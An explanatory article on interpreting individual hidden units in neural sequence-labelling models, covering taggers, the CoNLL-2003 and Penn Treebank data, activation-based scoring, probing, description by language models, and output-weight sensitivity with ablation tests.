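# Explaining Individual Hidden Units in Sequence Labelling Models: Attribution, Probing and Ablation

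## Sequence labelling models and their hidden units

Sequence labelling assigns each element of a sequence one tag from a fixed set. In language processing, the elements are nearly always the words of a sentence. A part-of-speech tagger marks each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, while a named entity recogniser picks out the names of people, places and organisations. Since the mid-2010s, most taggers have been neural networks trained on sentences whose tags are already known.

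A neural tagger turns each word into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and computes the tag from that list. Each number is a hidden unit (most papers call it a neuron), and the value it takes for one word in one sentence is its activation. The network's designer does not choose what each unit stands for. Training determines that, and the only record is the network's weights. Researchers study whether a single unit, or a handful, does something a person can name, such as marking the start of a place name, and whether the tags depend on it. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists several uses for such findings, including controlling a model's biases and shrinking a model by removing its less useful units.

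### One sentence, three sets of tags

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a named entity recognition competition and illustrates its data with a short news sentence, shown below with three tags per word.

| Word | Part of speech | Chunk | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.N. | NNP | B-NP | B-ORG |
| official | NN | I-NP | O |
| Ekeus | NNP | I-NP | B-PER |
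| heads | VBZ | B-VP | O |
| for | IN | B-PP | O |
| Baghdad | NNP | B-NP | B-LOC |
| . | . | O | O |

In the part-of-speech column, NNP is a proper noun, NN a common noun, VBZ a present-tense verb in the third person singular, and IN a preposition. The next column divides the sentence into chunks, which *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) describes as non-overlapping groups of syntactically related words. "U.N. official Ekeus" is one noun phrase (NP), and the verb phrase (VP) and prepositional phrase (PP) have one word each.

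A chunk or entity can span several words, but the tagger must give each word its own tag. In the BIO scheme, B marks the first word of a phrase, I marks any later word of the same phrase, and O marks a word outside every phrase. In "Rolf Ekeus", for example, "Rolf" is tagged B-PER and "Ekeus" I-PER. The competition uses four entity types (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous), each with a B and an I tag, so there are nine tags including O.

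The letters do not mean the same thing in every paper. The original competition files use an older scheme in which I also opens a phrase, and B appears only at the start of a phrase that directly follows another of the same type, so "Baghdad" is tagged I-LOC. *Named Entity Recognition with Bidirectional LSTM-CNNs* (Chiu and Nichols, 2015) adds tags for the last word of an entity and for single-word entities. A unit that favours B-LOC in a BIO tagger might therefore have no exact counterpart in Chiu and Nichols's network, even if both networks treat place names in much the same way.

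### From words to tags

In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) built a very simple entity tagger to study its units. It has one hidden layer of 50 units, and its computation has three steps.

The network first looks up a word vector, a list of numbers that it stores for each word in its vocabulary. The vector for "Baghdad" is the same in every sentence.

An encoder then mixes in the context. In this tagger the encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network, which means that it works through the sentence word by word and carries its state along. The state has two parts of equal length, a cell vector c and a hidden vector h. At each word the LSTM computes three gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word vector and the previous state. The forget gate f scales down the old cell and the input gate i scales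 the new material. Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, give the update as

c_t = f_t * c_{t−1} + i_t * tanh(W_xc x_t + W_hc h_{t−1} + b_c)

where x_t is the vector of word t, the W terms are weight matrices, b_c is a constant vector and * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output gate o then decides how much of the cell to expose:

h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)

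An LSTM unit's activation lies between −1 and 1, since o lies between 0 and 1 and tanh between −1 and 1. A cell entry can hold a large value while its output gate is nearly closed. The activation is then close to zero, and the stored value has almost no effect on the current tag, though it can still affect later ones.

In the last step the output layer, a weight matrix W with one column per tag, turns the hidden vector into scores. The score of tag j is a weighted sum over the units:

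score_j = W_1j h_1 + W_2j h_2 + … + W_50,j h_50

With 50 units and nine tags, the layer has 450 weights. The softmax function converts the nine scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "Baghdad" scores 3 for B-LOC, 1 for B-ORG and 0 for the other seven tags. B-LOC then gets a probability of about 67% and B-ORG about 9%, so the tagger outputs B-LOC. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a unit that adds the same amount to all nine scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

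This tagger runs from left to right only, so the activations at "U.N." cannot reflect the word "official" that follows. Most practical taggers add a second LSTM that runs from right to left. Chiu and Nichols give each direction its own output layer and add the two sets of log-probabilities. Every unit in such a network still belongs to one direction, so in a single-layer model its activation depends only on the current word and the words on one side of it.

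Many taggers also place a conditional random field (CRF) on top, which adds a learned score for each pair of neighbouring tags to the scores for the individual words. An unlikely pair, such as B-LOC followed by I-PER, can get a very low score. The tagger then chooses the tag sequence with the highest total score for the whole sentence.

Using a simpler model lowers accuracy somewhat. Xin and colleagues report an F1 score of 86.4 for their tagger, against 89.5 for a bidirectional LSTM with a CRF from the same software toolkit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the entities found that are correct) and recall (the share of the true entities that are found). An entity counts as correct only if its boundaries and type both match.

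A transformer replaces the encoder and can keep the same output layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention computes, for each word, a weighted average over vectors from all the words of the sentence, with weights that depend on how well the words match. A feed-forward block then processes each word separately:

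FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

A residual connection around each part adds the part's input to its output before a normalisation step. Each layer thus adds to a word's vector as the vector passes up through the model.

Transformers usually split rare words into pieces, so researchers have to choose how to represent the whole word. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the transformer of that name, describes an entity tagger that feeds the first piece of each word to the output layer, with no CRF. In studies of individual units, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) use the last piece in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, while Antverg and Belinkov (2021) average all the pieces in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. The same unit in the same model can therefore have three different activations for a word, depending on the method.

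### What counts as a unit

In an LSTM tagger, the usual unit is one entry of h, which is the definition Xin and colleagues use. In a transformer, "unit" can mean at least two things. A hidden-state dimension is one coordinate of the vector that passes from layer to layer. A feed-forward neuron is one entry of max(0, x W_1 + b_1), the longer vector inside the feed-forward block. The original transformer has 512 hidden-state dimensions and 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Its feed-forward neurons are never negative, whereas a hidden-state dimension can take either sign and accumulates what successive layers add to it.

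Researchers use "neuron" for all of these. Durrani and colleagues mean one dimension of a layer's output. They pool the layers, which gives 9,984 neurons for BERT (13 layers of 768, counting the word vectors at the bottom) and 3,072 for ELMo, an older language model built on LSTMs. Sajjad and colleagues use the word for a single output dimension of any component, such as one of an attention head's 64 outputs, and note that others write "features", "experts" or "units". Two papers' lists of "the top 50 neurons" for verbs may therefore contain different kinds of object, and the kind chosen affects the findings.

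### Three questions about a unit

The simplest question about a unit is what it responds to. To find out, researchers run many sentences through the network, record the unit's activation for each word, and look at the words with the highest values or compare the unit's average activation across tags. These activation statistics can reveal a unit that is high on place names and low elsewhere. But if the unit's output weight for B-LOC is close to zero, its activation adds almost nothing directly to that tag's score.

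Researchers can also test what information a unit encodes by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode that property. Probing suits groups of units because a probe can combine several weak signals. It cannot by itself show that the network relies on any of these signals, because the probe learns its own weights.

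We can also ask how much the network's output depends on the unit. In a simple tagger, the tag scores are sums, so we can read off each unit's term directly. In deeper networks, gradient methods estimate a unit's effect through the layers above it. Ablation overwrites the activation, typically with zero, and measures the change in output. Antverg and Belinkov count information as used if modifying the units that carry it changes the model's prediction. They compared encoded and used information in two multilingual transformers and found that the two overlap but are not identical. Sajjad and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey, and of the main families of methods they mark only ablation and attribution as connected to the model's predictions.

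Attribution divides the credit for a number among the things that produced it. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), which describes an open-source library for attribution, distinguishes three kinds. The first divides an output score, such as the score of B-LOC on "Baghdad", among the input words, and might show that "for" contributed to it. The second, layer attribution, divides the same score among the units of a hidden layer. The third, neuron attribution, divides a single unit's activation among the input words. The last two names are easy to confuse. Heat maps over the words of a sentence, the most common figures in this literature, don't show how much each hidden unit contributed to a score. Measuring that requires layer attribution.

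### Evidence from models that do not tag

Much of the evidence about units and tags does not come from taggers. It comes from translation models and language models (networks that predict missing or following words), which no one trained on tags. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ran 20,000 sentences through LSTM models of both sorts, recorded the activations, and trained a linear classifier to predict each word's tag from them. Their classifier gives word i the label l with probability

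P(l | x_i) = exp(θ_l · z_i) / Σ_l′ exp(θ_l′ · z_i)

where z_i is the activation vector and θ_l the classifier's weights for label l. This is the output layer and softmax of the plain LSTM tagger over again. A linear classifier on frozen activations, meaning activations from a model whose own weights no longer change, is itself a tagger.

A linear classifier on a frozen model can be a good sequence labeller. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained such classifiers on several models. Their best part-of-speech accuracy on English newspaper text was 97.31%, from a version of ELMo, against 97.96% for the best earlier tagger without pretraining. The gap was larger for entity recognition, where the large version of BERT scored 84.44 against 91.38. When they put a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a further small network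 between the frozen ELMo activations and the tags, the entity score rose from 82.85 to 90.05. However, the added layers create units of their own, so this score no longer measures what is linearly available in the original ones. The same caution applies to the result in *BERT* that frozen features come within 0.3 F1 points of full training on entities (96.1 against 96.4 on development data), because that setup also added a two-layer LSTM.

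High accuracy on part-of-speech tagging is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier can do most of the task from the identity of the word alone. Dalvi and colleagues compared their classifiers with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. For English, the rule scored 91.6% and the classifier trained on a translation model's activations scored 93.5%. For French, the rule scored 92.8%, slightly more than the classifier trained on a language model's activations, which scored 92.4%.

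In the LSTM tagger, training on tags shaped the units, and the tag is the network's output. A frozen language model with a classifier instead has two outputs, the classifier's tag and the language model's next word, and a unit can matter to one and hardly at all to the other. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies part-of-speech units in Llama 3 and tests them by ablation inside the model. Ablating the units selected for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, against 4.5% for random units. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

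### The datasets

A few collections of tagged text supply nearly all the numbers in this field.

| Dataset | Text | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (English part) | Reuters news, 1996 | 9 BIO entity tags |
| Penn Treebank | American English, over 4.5 million words | 36 part-of-speech tags and 12 for punctuation and symbols |
| CoNLL-2000 | newspaper text | 22 chunk tags |
| CCGbank | Penn Treebank sentences | 1,272 supertags |
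| Universal Dependencies | treebanks in many languages | parts of speech and morphology |

The English training set of CoNLL-2003 has 14,987 sentences, 203,621 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and 23,499 entities. Most tokens are therefore labelled O. A tagger that always predicted O would be right on most tokens but find no entities, so entity results use F1 instead of accuracy. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder took the training articles from the end of August and the test articles from December 1996, so the names in the news had partly changed. The miscellaneous class includes both adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as a car rally, so it would be surprising if a single unit represented it neatly.

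*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) gives the size of the Penn Treebank. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) gives the tag counts for the Treebank, the chunking data and CCGbank. Taggers often train on a smaller standard portion of the Treebank. Huang and colleagues, for example, used about 950,000 tokens and 45 labels.

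CCGbank converts the Penn Treebank into combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's tag, or supertag, encodes how the word combines with its neighbours. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", an example from Sajjad and colleagues, "receives" has the supertag `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP`. Reading from the right, the verb takes a noun phrase after it, then a prepositional phrase, then a noun phrase before it, and the result is a declarative sentence. With 1,272 tags, supertagging is much closer to full parsing than part-of-speech tagging is, so experiments on units often compare the two tasks.

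Universal Dependencies applies one annotation scheme across languages. Antverg and Belinkov use its data for nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish, to predict attributes such as gender, number and tense. They include only words that have the attribute in question, so a gender probe has to distinguish masculine from feminine but doesn't have to detect whether a word has gender.

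## Describing a unit by the words that activate it

Collecting activation statistics takes the least work of any way to study a unit, because the researcher trains nothing new and leaves the network unchanged. The oldest version of the method needs a person to read the text, while in the newest a language model reads the text and writes the description.

### Colouring text

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one memory cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the line break, so it tracked line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the brackets after an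 "if", and one rose with indentation depth. In training, the error signal reached back at most 100 characters, yet the quotation cell tracked a quotation about 230 characters long.

The colours show tanh(c), the cell's value before the output gate acts on it, so a word can be bright blue while the unit's activation, h, is close to zero. Colouring by h would be better for relating the picture to the tags.

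Colouring shows a unit's whole range, including its zeros and negative values, but it is laborious. Sajjad and colleagues also call the method subjective and point out that nobody can look at every unit of a large network, so researchers shortlist units first, for example by picking those with unusually high or low variance. A person could view all 50 units of the tagger that Xin and colleagues built, at least on a few dozen sentences.

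### Listing the top-activating contexts

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, sorted units' activations instead of browsing them. Their model, Imaginet, consists of two recurrent networks trained on image captions. One predicts features of the image that the caption describes, and the other predicts the caption's next word. They fed in captions word by word, stored every unit's activation at every word, and sorted the activations for each unit. The contexts at the top of a unit's list, each made up of a word and the two or four words before it, describe the unit.

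In the image network, the top contexts of one unit were all about home electronics, such as "cords and cables". A unit in the next-word network responded strongly to a vehicle noun followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". Another had its 20 highest values on outdoor nouns that followed a preposition and an article, as in "in a baseball" and "on a grass". The length of the context matters because a list of single words would have shown the outdoor theme but not the grammatical pattern.

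Dalvi and colleagues used a linear classifier to pick out units in the encoder of an English–French translation model, then listed single words that activated those units.

| Unit | Label | Ten words with the highest activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | month | August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December |
| 1960 | negation | no, No, not, nothing, nor, neither, or, none, whether, appeal |
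| 1590 | number | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |

The labels fit most of the words, but "presidential" is not a month and "appeal" is not a negation. The encoder processes text in both directions and was trained on United Nations text, so "presidential" may score high because of a nearby date, or the unit may respond to something broader than months. The list doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the number unit responds to "3", "1995" or "fifty", because all ten places on the list are taken by two-digit numbers.

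### Two scores against a labelled property

With tagged text, researchers can start from a property and score every unit against it. Two scores need nothing but activations and labels.

The first is the difference in mean activation, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced under the name Probeless. Let q_n(z) be the mean activation of unit n on words with label z. The unit's score is

r_n = Σ_{z,z′} |q_n(z) − q_n(z′)|

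summed over pairs of labels, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, use a version for a single property C:

R(n, C) = (mean activation on words with C) − (mean activation on all other words)

The second score is intersection over union (IoU). Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, turn each unit into a yes-or-no detector that counts as active when its activation exceeds a threshold δ. The score is then

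IoU(n, C) = (number of words where n is active and C holds) / (number of words where n is active or C holds)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

This example uses the six words "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", the property "is a name", and three units with invented activations. Each unit counts as active on the three words where its activation is highest.

| Word | Name | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
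|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.N. | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| official | no | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ekeus | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| heads | no | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| for | no | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Baghdad | yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| **Mean difference** | | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| **IoU** | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Unit A averages 0.6 on the names and 0 on the other words. The three words that activate it most are "U.N.", "Baghdad" and "official", so two words are both active and names, four are at least one of these, and the IoU is 2/4. Unit B separates the names from the other words without error, but its activations are small, so its mean difference is lower than unit A's. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation reverses the order, giving about 1.9 for B and 1.5 for A. Setting a separate threshold for each unit avoids this problem because the threshold changes with the unit's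 scale.

Unit C also separates the names perfectly, by going negative. Its IoU is zero, and it ranks last under the signed difference of Fan and colleagues but first under the absolute difference of Antverg and Belinkov. Two papers that both report "Probeless" scores can therefore rank such a unit differently.

The threshold matters as much as the sign. In an image classifier, Mu and Andreas counted a unit as active on the top 0.5% of its values. In a sentence-pair classifier whose units are never negative, they counted it as active on every value above zero. In the CoNLL-2003 training text, about 11.5% of tokens begin an entity. With the 0.5% threshold, even a unit that fired only on those tokens could reach an IoU of at most about 0.04 with the entity-beginning label.

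The mean difference can overrate a unit when the property is rare. Suppose that 10 words in 1,000 are place names, and a unit has activation 1 on those 10 and on 10 unrelated words, and 0 elsewhere. Its mean difference is 1 − 10/990, or 0.99, almost the score of a perfect unit, while its IoU is 0.5. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores by either deleting half of a concept's labels or adding spurious ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests, and the mean difference was among those that failed. Their tests concern choosing the best description for a given unit, whereas Probeless chooses the best units for a given property, but the problem with rare properties affects both uses.

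Probeless remains popular because it needs only averaging and sorting, and because Antverg and Belinkov found that it tends to select units the model uses. It also gives fairly consistent results across languages. In one layer of a multilingual transformer, its top 100 units for grammatical number in Spanish and its top 100 in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

A single label may be too simple to describe a unit, so Mu and Andreas search for logical combinations of labels, adding one label at a time with "and", "or" or "not" and keeping the ten best formulas at each step. In the image classifier, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels scored 0.17 and covered baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, so the unit detects sports grounds in general. Their language experiment scored units that represent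 a pair of sentences in a model that decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. One unit was active when "man" occurred in the first sentence but not in the second.

### What the highest values leave out

A list of top-activating words shows only one end of a unit's range. In the translation encoders, Dalvi and colleagues found a verb unit, number 1902, with high positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and high negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated". Judged by its top ten words, it would look like a present-tense unit. The mean difference can also miss the unit's response to verbs. If the unit averaged 0.8 on present-tense verbs and −0.8 on an equal number of past-tense verbs, its mean over all verbs would be zero, the same as for a unit that ignores verbs. With separate labels for the two tenses, the difference between the means would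 be 1.6.

The activation of unit 1903 rises over the course of a sentence, from strongly negative at the beginning to near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. A list of its top words would contain whatever tends to end sentences, so a reader could easily mistake the unit for a punctuation unit. Colouring text by activation makes the gradient obvious.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *FADE* that most checks based on activations look only at positive values. Ignoring negative values matters for LSTM units and hidden-state dimensions, but not for the original transformer's feed-forward neurons.

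Looking only at the top examples also favours descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that is active on three pictures of pets and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A person who sees only the three active pictures will agree that "pet" and "animal" both fit all of them. IoU, which also counts the inactive pictures, gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5. Similarly, a unit that responds only to place names could be described as responding to names of every kind if nobody looked at its values on the names of people and organisations.

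### Generating text for a unit

Sorting a corpus can only turn up text that the corpus contains. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, describe two ways this misleads. If a unit responds to two topics that rarely occur together, the list will show only one of them. A unit may also seem to depend on grammar because the corpus contains no ungrammatical text to compare with.

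Poerner and colleagues instead construct the text that activates a unit most. This is straightforward in image models, where a program can follow the gradient and adjust each pixel slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts. They therefore give every position in a five-word text a probability for each word in the vocabulary, feed the network the weighted average of the word vectors, and follow the gradient to raise the probabilities of words that increase the activation. Gumbel softmax adds random noise and gradually forces nearly all the probability onto one word per position. The most probable word at each position goes into the final text.

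They applied this to a reimplementation of Imaginet. One output unit scores "race" as the next word. The highest-scoring corpus text for this unit was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45, which suggests that the unit responds to horse racing. The generated text mixed horse and motorcycle words and scored 13.32, so the unit responds to racing more generally. For a food unit in the image network, the highest-scoring corpus text was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. The generated text was a string of food words (plus a stray "fangs") and scored 64.46 without any function words. The corpus text contained "a" and "and" only because captions do.

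Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, did not require the input to correspond to real words. For each of 924 units in BERT, they optimised a free input vector and compared the activation it produced with that of the best single word in the vocabulary. Mean activation was 42.5 for the optimised vectors and 1.3 for the best words. The optimised vectors did not resemble any word. Their mean cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

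Baeumel and colleagues conclude that naming a unit after its most activating word is not faithful to what the unit encodes. The evidence for taggers is weaker than the 3% suggests. Taggers never have to process such vectors in real sentences. The experiment also used single words without context, so a unit that needs a phrase to become active would look weak in this comparison.

### One unit, several corpora

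In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most activated the same units in four collections of text. They used the final layer of BERT without further training and represented each sentence by the vector at the special first position.

The top sentences for unit 221 differed across three datasets, though each list on its own would support a confident label. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date ("On 16 June 2006"). In novels, they showed characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

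Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or top-activating. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for units, 82% of those for random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of all the units) and 14% of the random sets. Since they found patterns for random directions about as often as for single units, finding a pattern for a unit is no evidence that the unit is special. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

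Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier can separate the collections with high accuracy, so the extreme sentences in any direction differ between collections. Second, sentences on similar topics lie close together within a region, so the sentences at the extreme tend to share a topic whatever the unit does. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of directions, while another reported 1.6 patterns per direction.

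Some regularities held across collections. For each pair of a unit and a common word, the researchers checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activation. It did for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. The stable words were mostly function words such as "can", "is" and "that".

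The researchers studied sentence vectors and left word-level activations to future work, so their experiment does not show that a place-name unit in a tagger is an illusion. Their advice to test every description on several datasets still applies. The CoNLL-2003 test articles are a weak check because they come from the same news agency and year as the training articles.

### Scores for one unit at a time

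Fan and colleagues note that Probeless and IoU both score each unit without regard to the others. Sajjad and colleagues list this as the main limitation of methods based on corpus statistics, because such methods cannot find units that represent a property only in combination.

Suppose two units both swing widely with a word's position in the sentence. On every name the first is 0.2 higher than the second, and on every other word it is 0.2 lower. Each unit's mean activation differs between names and other words by only about 0.2, which is small beside its swings, so both would rank low. Subtracting the second from the first identifies names without error, and a tagger's output layer can do that subtraction with one positive and one negative weight.

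### Descriptions written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also had language models write the descriptions. The model receives the texts that activate a unit most and returns a phrase such as "names of months". This method can label thousands of units, but *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, warns that the wording depends heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes it.

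Researchers often check a description by simulation, in which a language model reads only the description and predicts the unit's activation on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Oikarinen and colleagues accept correlation as a measure, but object to computing it on a mixture of top-activating and random text, as several studies have done to save effort. They also recommend testing a description on data that was not used to produce it.

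Puri and colleagues replace the single score with four:

- **Clarity** compares activations on text that a language model writes from the description with activations on random natural text. If p is the share of pairs in which the written text gives the higher activation, the score is |2p − 1|, so a unit that goes strongly negative on the concept also counts.
- **Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural text, after a language model has rated whether each sample expresses the concept.
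- **Purity** falls when unrelated text also produces high activations.
- **Faithfulness** is the one score that involves intervention. The researchers multiply the activation by various factors and measure how much more often the concept appears in the text that the network generates.

They applied the scores to existing descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many units with high simulation scores had low purity, meaning that they also responded strongly to text outside the description. Compared with the whole sample, the tenth of units with the best simulation scores did slightly better on clarity and responsiveness but worse on purity. In one example, a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" had the description "belt". Text written from that description does not activate the feature, so the description has low clarity even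 though it looks close to correct.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a check similar to clarity. A language model writes 40 examples that should activate the unit and 40 neutral ones, which it is told to make completely unrelated to the description. In another check, a language model has to pick the right description for an activating sentence from five options. Both checks can expose a wrong description, but they tend to pass one that is slightly too narrow. For example, if a unit responds to all names but its description is "place names", the written examples will activate it and the unrelated text will not, so the description will pass.

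Tagged text provides the harder cases. For a unit described as "place names", the names of people and organisations in CoNLL-2003 are near misses, and each one that activates the unit lowers the F1 or IoU between the unit's active words and the location tags.

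## A unit's direct contribution to each tag

In the output layer of the 50-unit tagger that Xin and colleagues built, each tag's score is a sum with one term per unit, so they could calculate exactly how much each unit adds to each score. These contributions show which tag a unit favours, which can't be determined from the words that activate it.

### Contribution and sensitivity

For one word, the contribution of unit i to tag j is the unit's activation multiplied by its output weight for that tag:

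u_ij = W_ij h_i

If a unit has activation 0.6 at "Baghdad" and output weights of 2 for B-LOC and −1 for B-PER, it adds 1.2 to the B-LOC score and subtracts 0.6 from the B-PER score. A large negative contribution is evidence against the tag.

The contribution changes from word to word. To get one number per unit and tag, Xin and colleagues define the sensitivity:

s_ij = (mean of u_ij over words tagged j) − (mean of u_ij over all other words)

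They average over the CoNLL-2003 development set, which has 3,466 sentences and 51,578 tokens according to *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (2016). Sorting the units by s_ij gives the ranking for tag j.

"Words tagged j" means the words to which the tagger gives tag j, correctly or not, so sensitivity describes the tagger's decisions, including its mistakes. Selecting words this way also raises the sensitivities. A word receives the tag B-LOC because its contributions to B-LOC add up to a high score, so on those words the contributions tend to be above average regardless of what the units have learned. Even a tagger with random weights would have positive sensitivities on average. In the published table of 450 values, fewer than a fifth are negative, and they range from −0.26 to 2.40. Xin and colleagues give no figures for an untrained tagger, so it is hard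 to conclude much from a sensitivity of 0.1 or 0.2.

The sensitivities of the 50 units for one tag sum to the tag's average score on the words that receive it, minus its average score on all other words. For B-LOC, the published values sum to about 12.8. The top three units contribute 31% of that sum, and the top ten contribute 71%.

### Weight times difference in activation

The output weight W_ij is the same for every word, so it can move outside both averages:

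s_ij = W_ij × (mean of h_i over words tagged j − mean of h_i over all other words)

The term in brackets is the difference in mean activation, computed on predicted tags. Sensitivity is therefore the output weight multiplied by this difference, whereas other methods rank units by only one of these factors.

Ranking units by weight or activation difference alone can mislead. Suppose a unit has a weight of 3 for B-LOC, but its mean activation is only 0.01 higher on words tagged B-LOC than on other words. It would rank near the top by weight, yet its sensitivity is 0.03. A second unit with a difference of 1.2 and a weight of 0.05 would rank first by activation difference, but its sensitivity is 0.06. A third unit with a weight of 1.5 and a difference of 0.8 contributes far more to the tag, with a sensitivity of 1.2.

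The product also doesn't depend on how a unit's scale is divided between its activations and its output weights. If the activations doubled and the weights halved, every tag score and every sensitivity would stay the same, but the unit would rise in a ranking by activation and fall in a ranking by weight.

Sensitivity also correctly credits units that respond by going negative. If a unit averages 0.8 lower on names and has a weight of −2, its sensitivity is +1.6. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes a unit that stores a singular subject as a negative value. Its output weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the product raises the scores of those forms.

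### The 50 units of the tagger

These are the sensitivities of six of the 50 units:

| Tag | Unit 7 | Unit 10 | Unit 17 | Unit 19 | Unit 28 | Unit 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| I-PER | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B-LOC | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| I-LOC | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.19 | 1.71 | 0.26 |
| B-ORG | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
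| I-ORG | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| B-MISC | −0.08 | 1.05 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| I-MISC | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1.29 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.00 |
| O | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 2.40 | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Unit 10 contributes to B-MISC and almost nothing else. Unit 17 contributes to both B-LOC and I-MISC, and unit 7 contributes to no tag. Unit 28 has the highest sensitivity of all 50 units for I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC, but its sensitivity for I-PER is only 0.20. Xin and colleagues conclude that each tag depends on several units but not all, and that the way the contribution is divided among units varies by tag. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues cites the study as evidence that some units have a single role while others have several.

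Unit 17's high sensitivities for B-LOC and I-MISC can be explained in more than one way, because a sensitivity is positive when the weight and the activation difference are both positive or both negative. The unit may be high on both the beginnings of place names (B-LOC) and the later words of miscellaneous names (I-MISC). Or it may be high on the first and low on the second, with a positive weight for B-LOC and a negative weight for I-MISC. In that case the unit helps to tell the two tags apart and has no single meaning that covers both. Printing the weights beside the sensitivities would show which explanation is right, but the published tables contain only the products.

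### Ablating units in ranked order

Xin and colleagues tested their rankings by ablation. They set the activation of the top-ranked unit for a tag to zero, then the top two, and so on up to 25 units, and measured accuracy for each tag after each step. They ranked the units on the development set and measured accuracy on the test set, so the ablation also tested whether the rankings generalized to new text.

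They did this for two pairs of tags, B-PER with B-MISC and B-LOC with I-ORG. In all four runs, accuracy fell much faster on the tag whose ranking they used than on other tags. When they ablated units in the order for B-PER, for example, accuracy fell far more on B-PER than on B-MISC, and the reverse happened when they used the order for B-MISC. This is good evidence that the rankings are specific to their tags.

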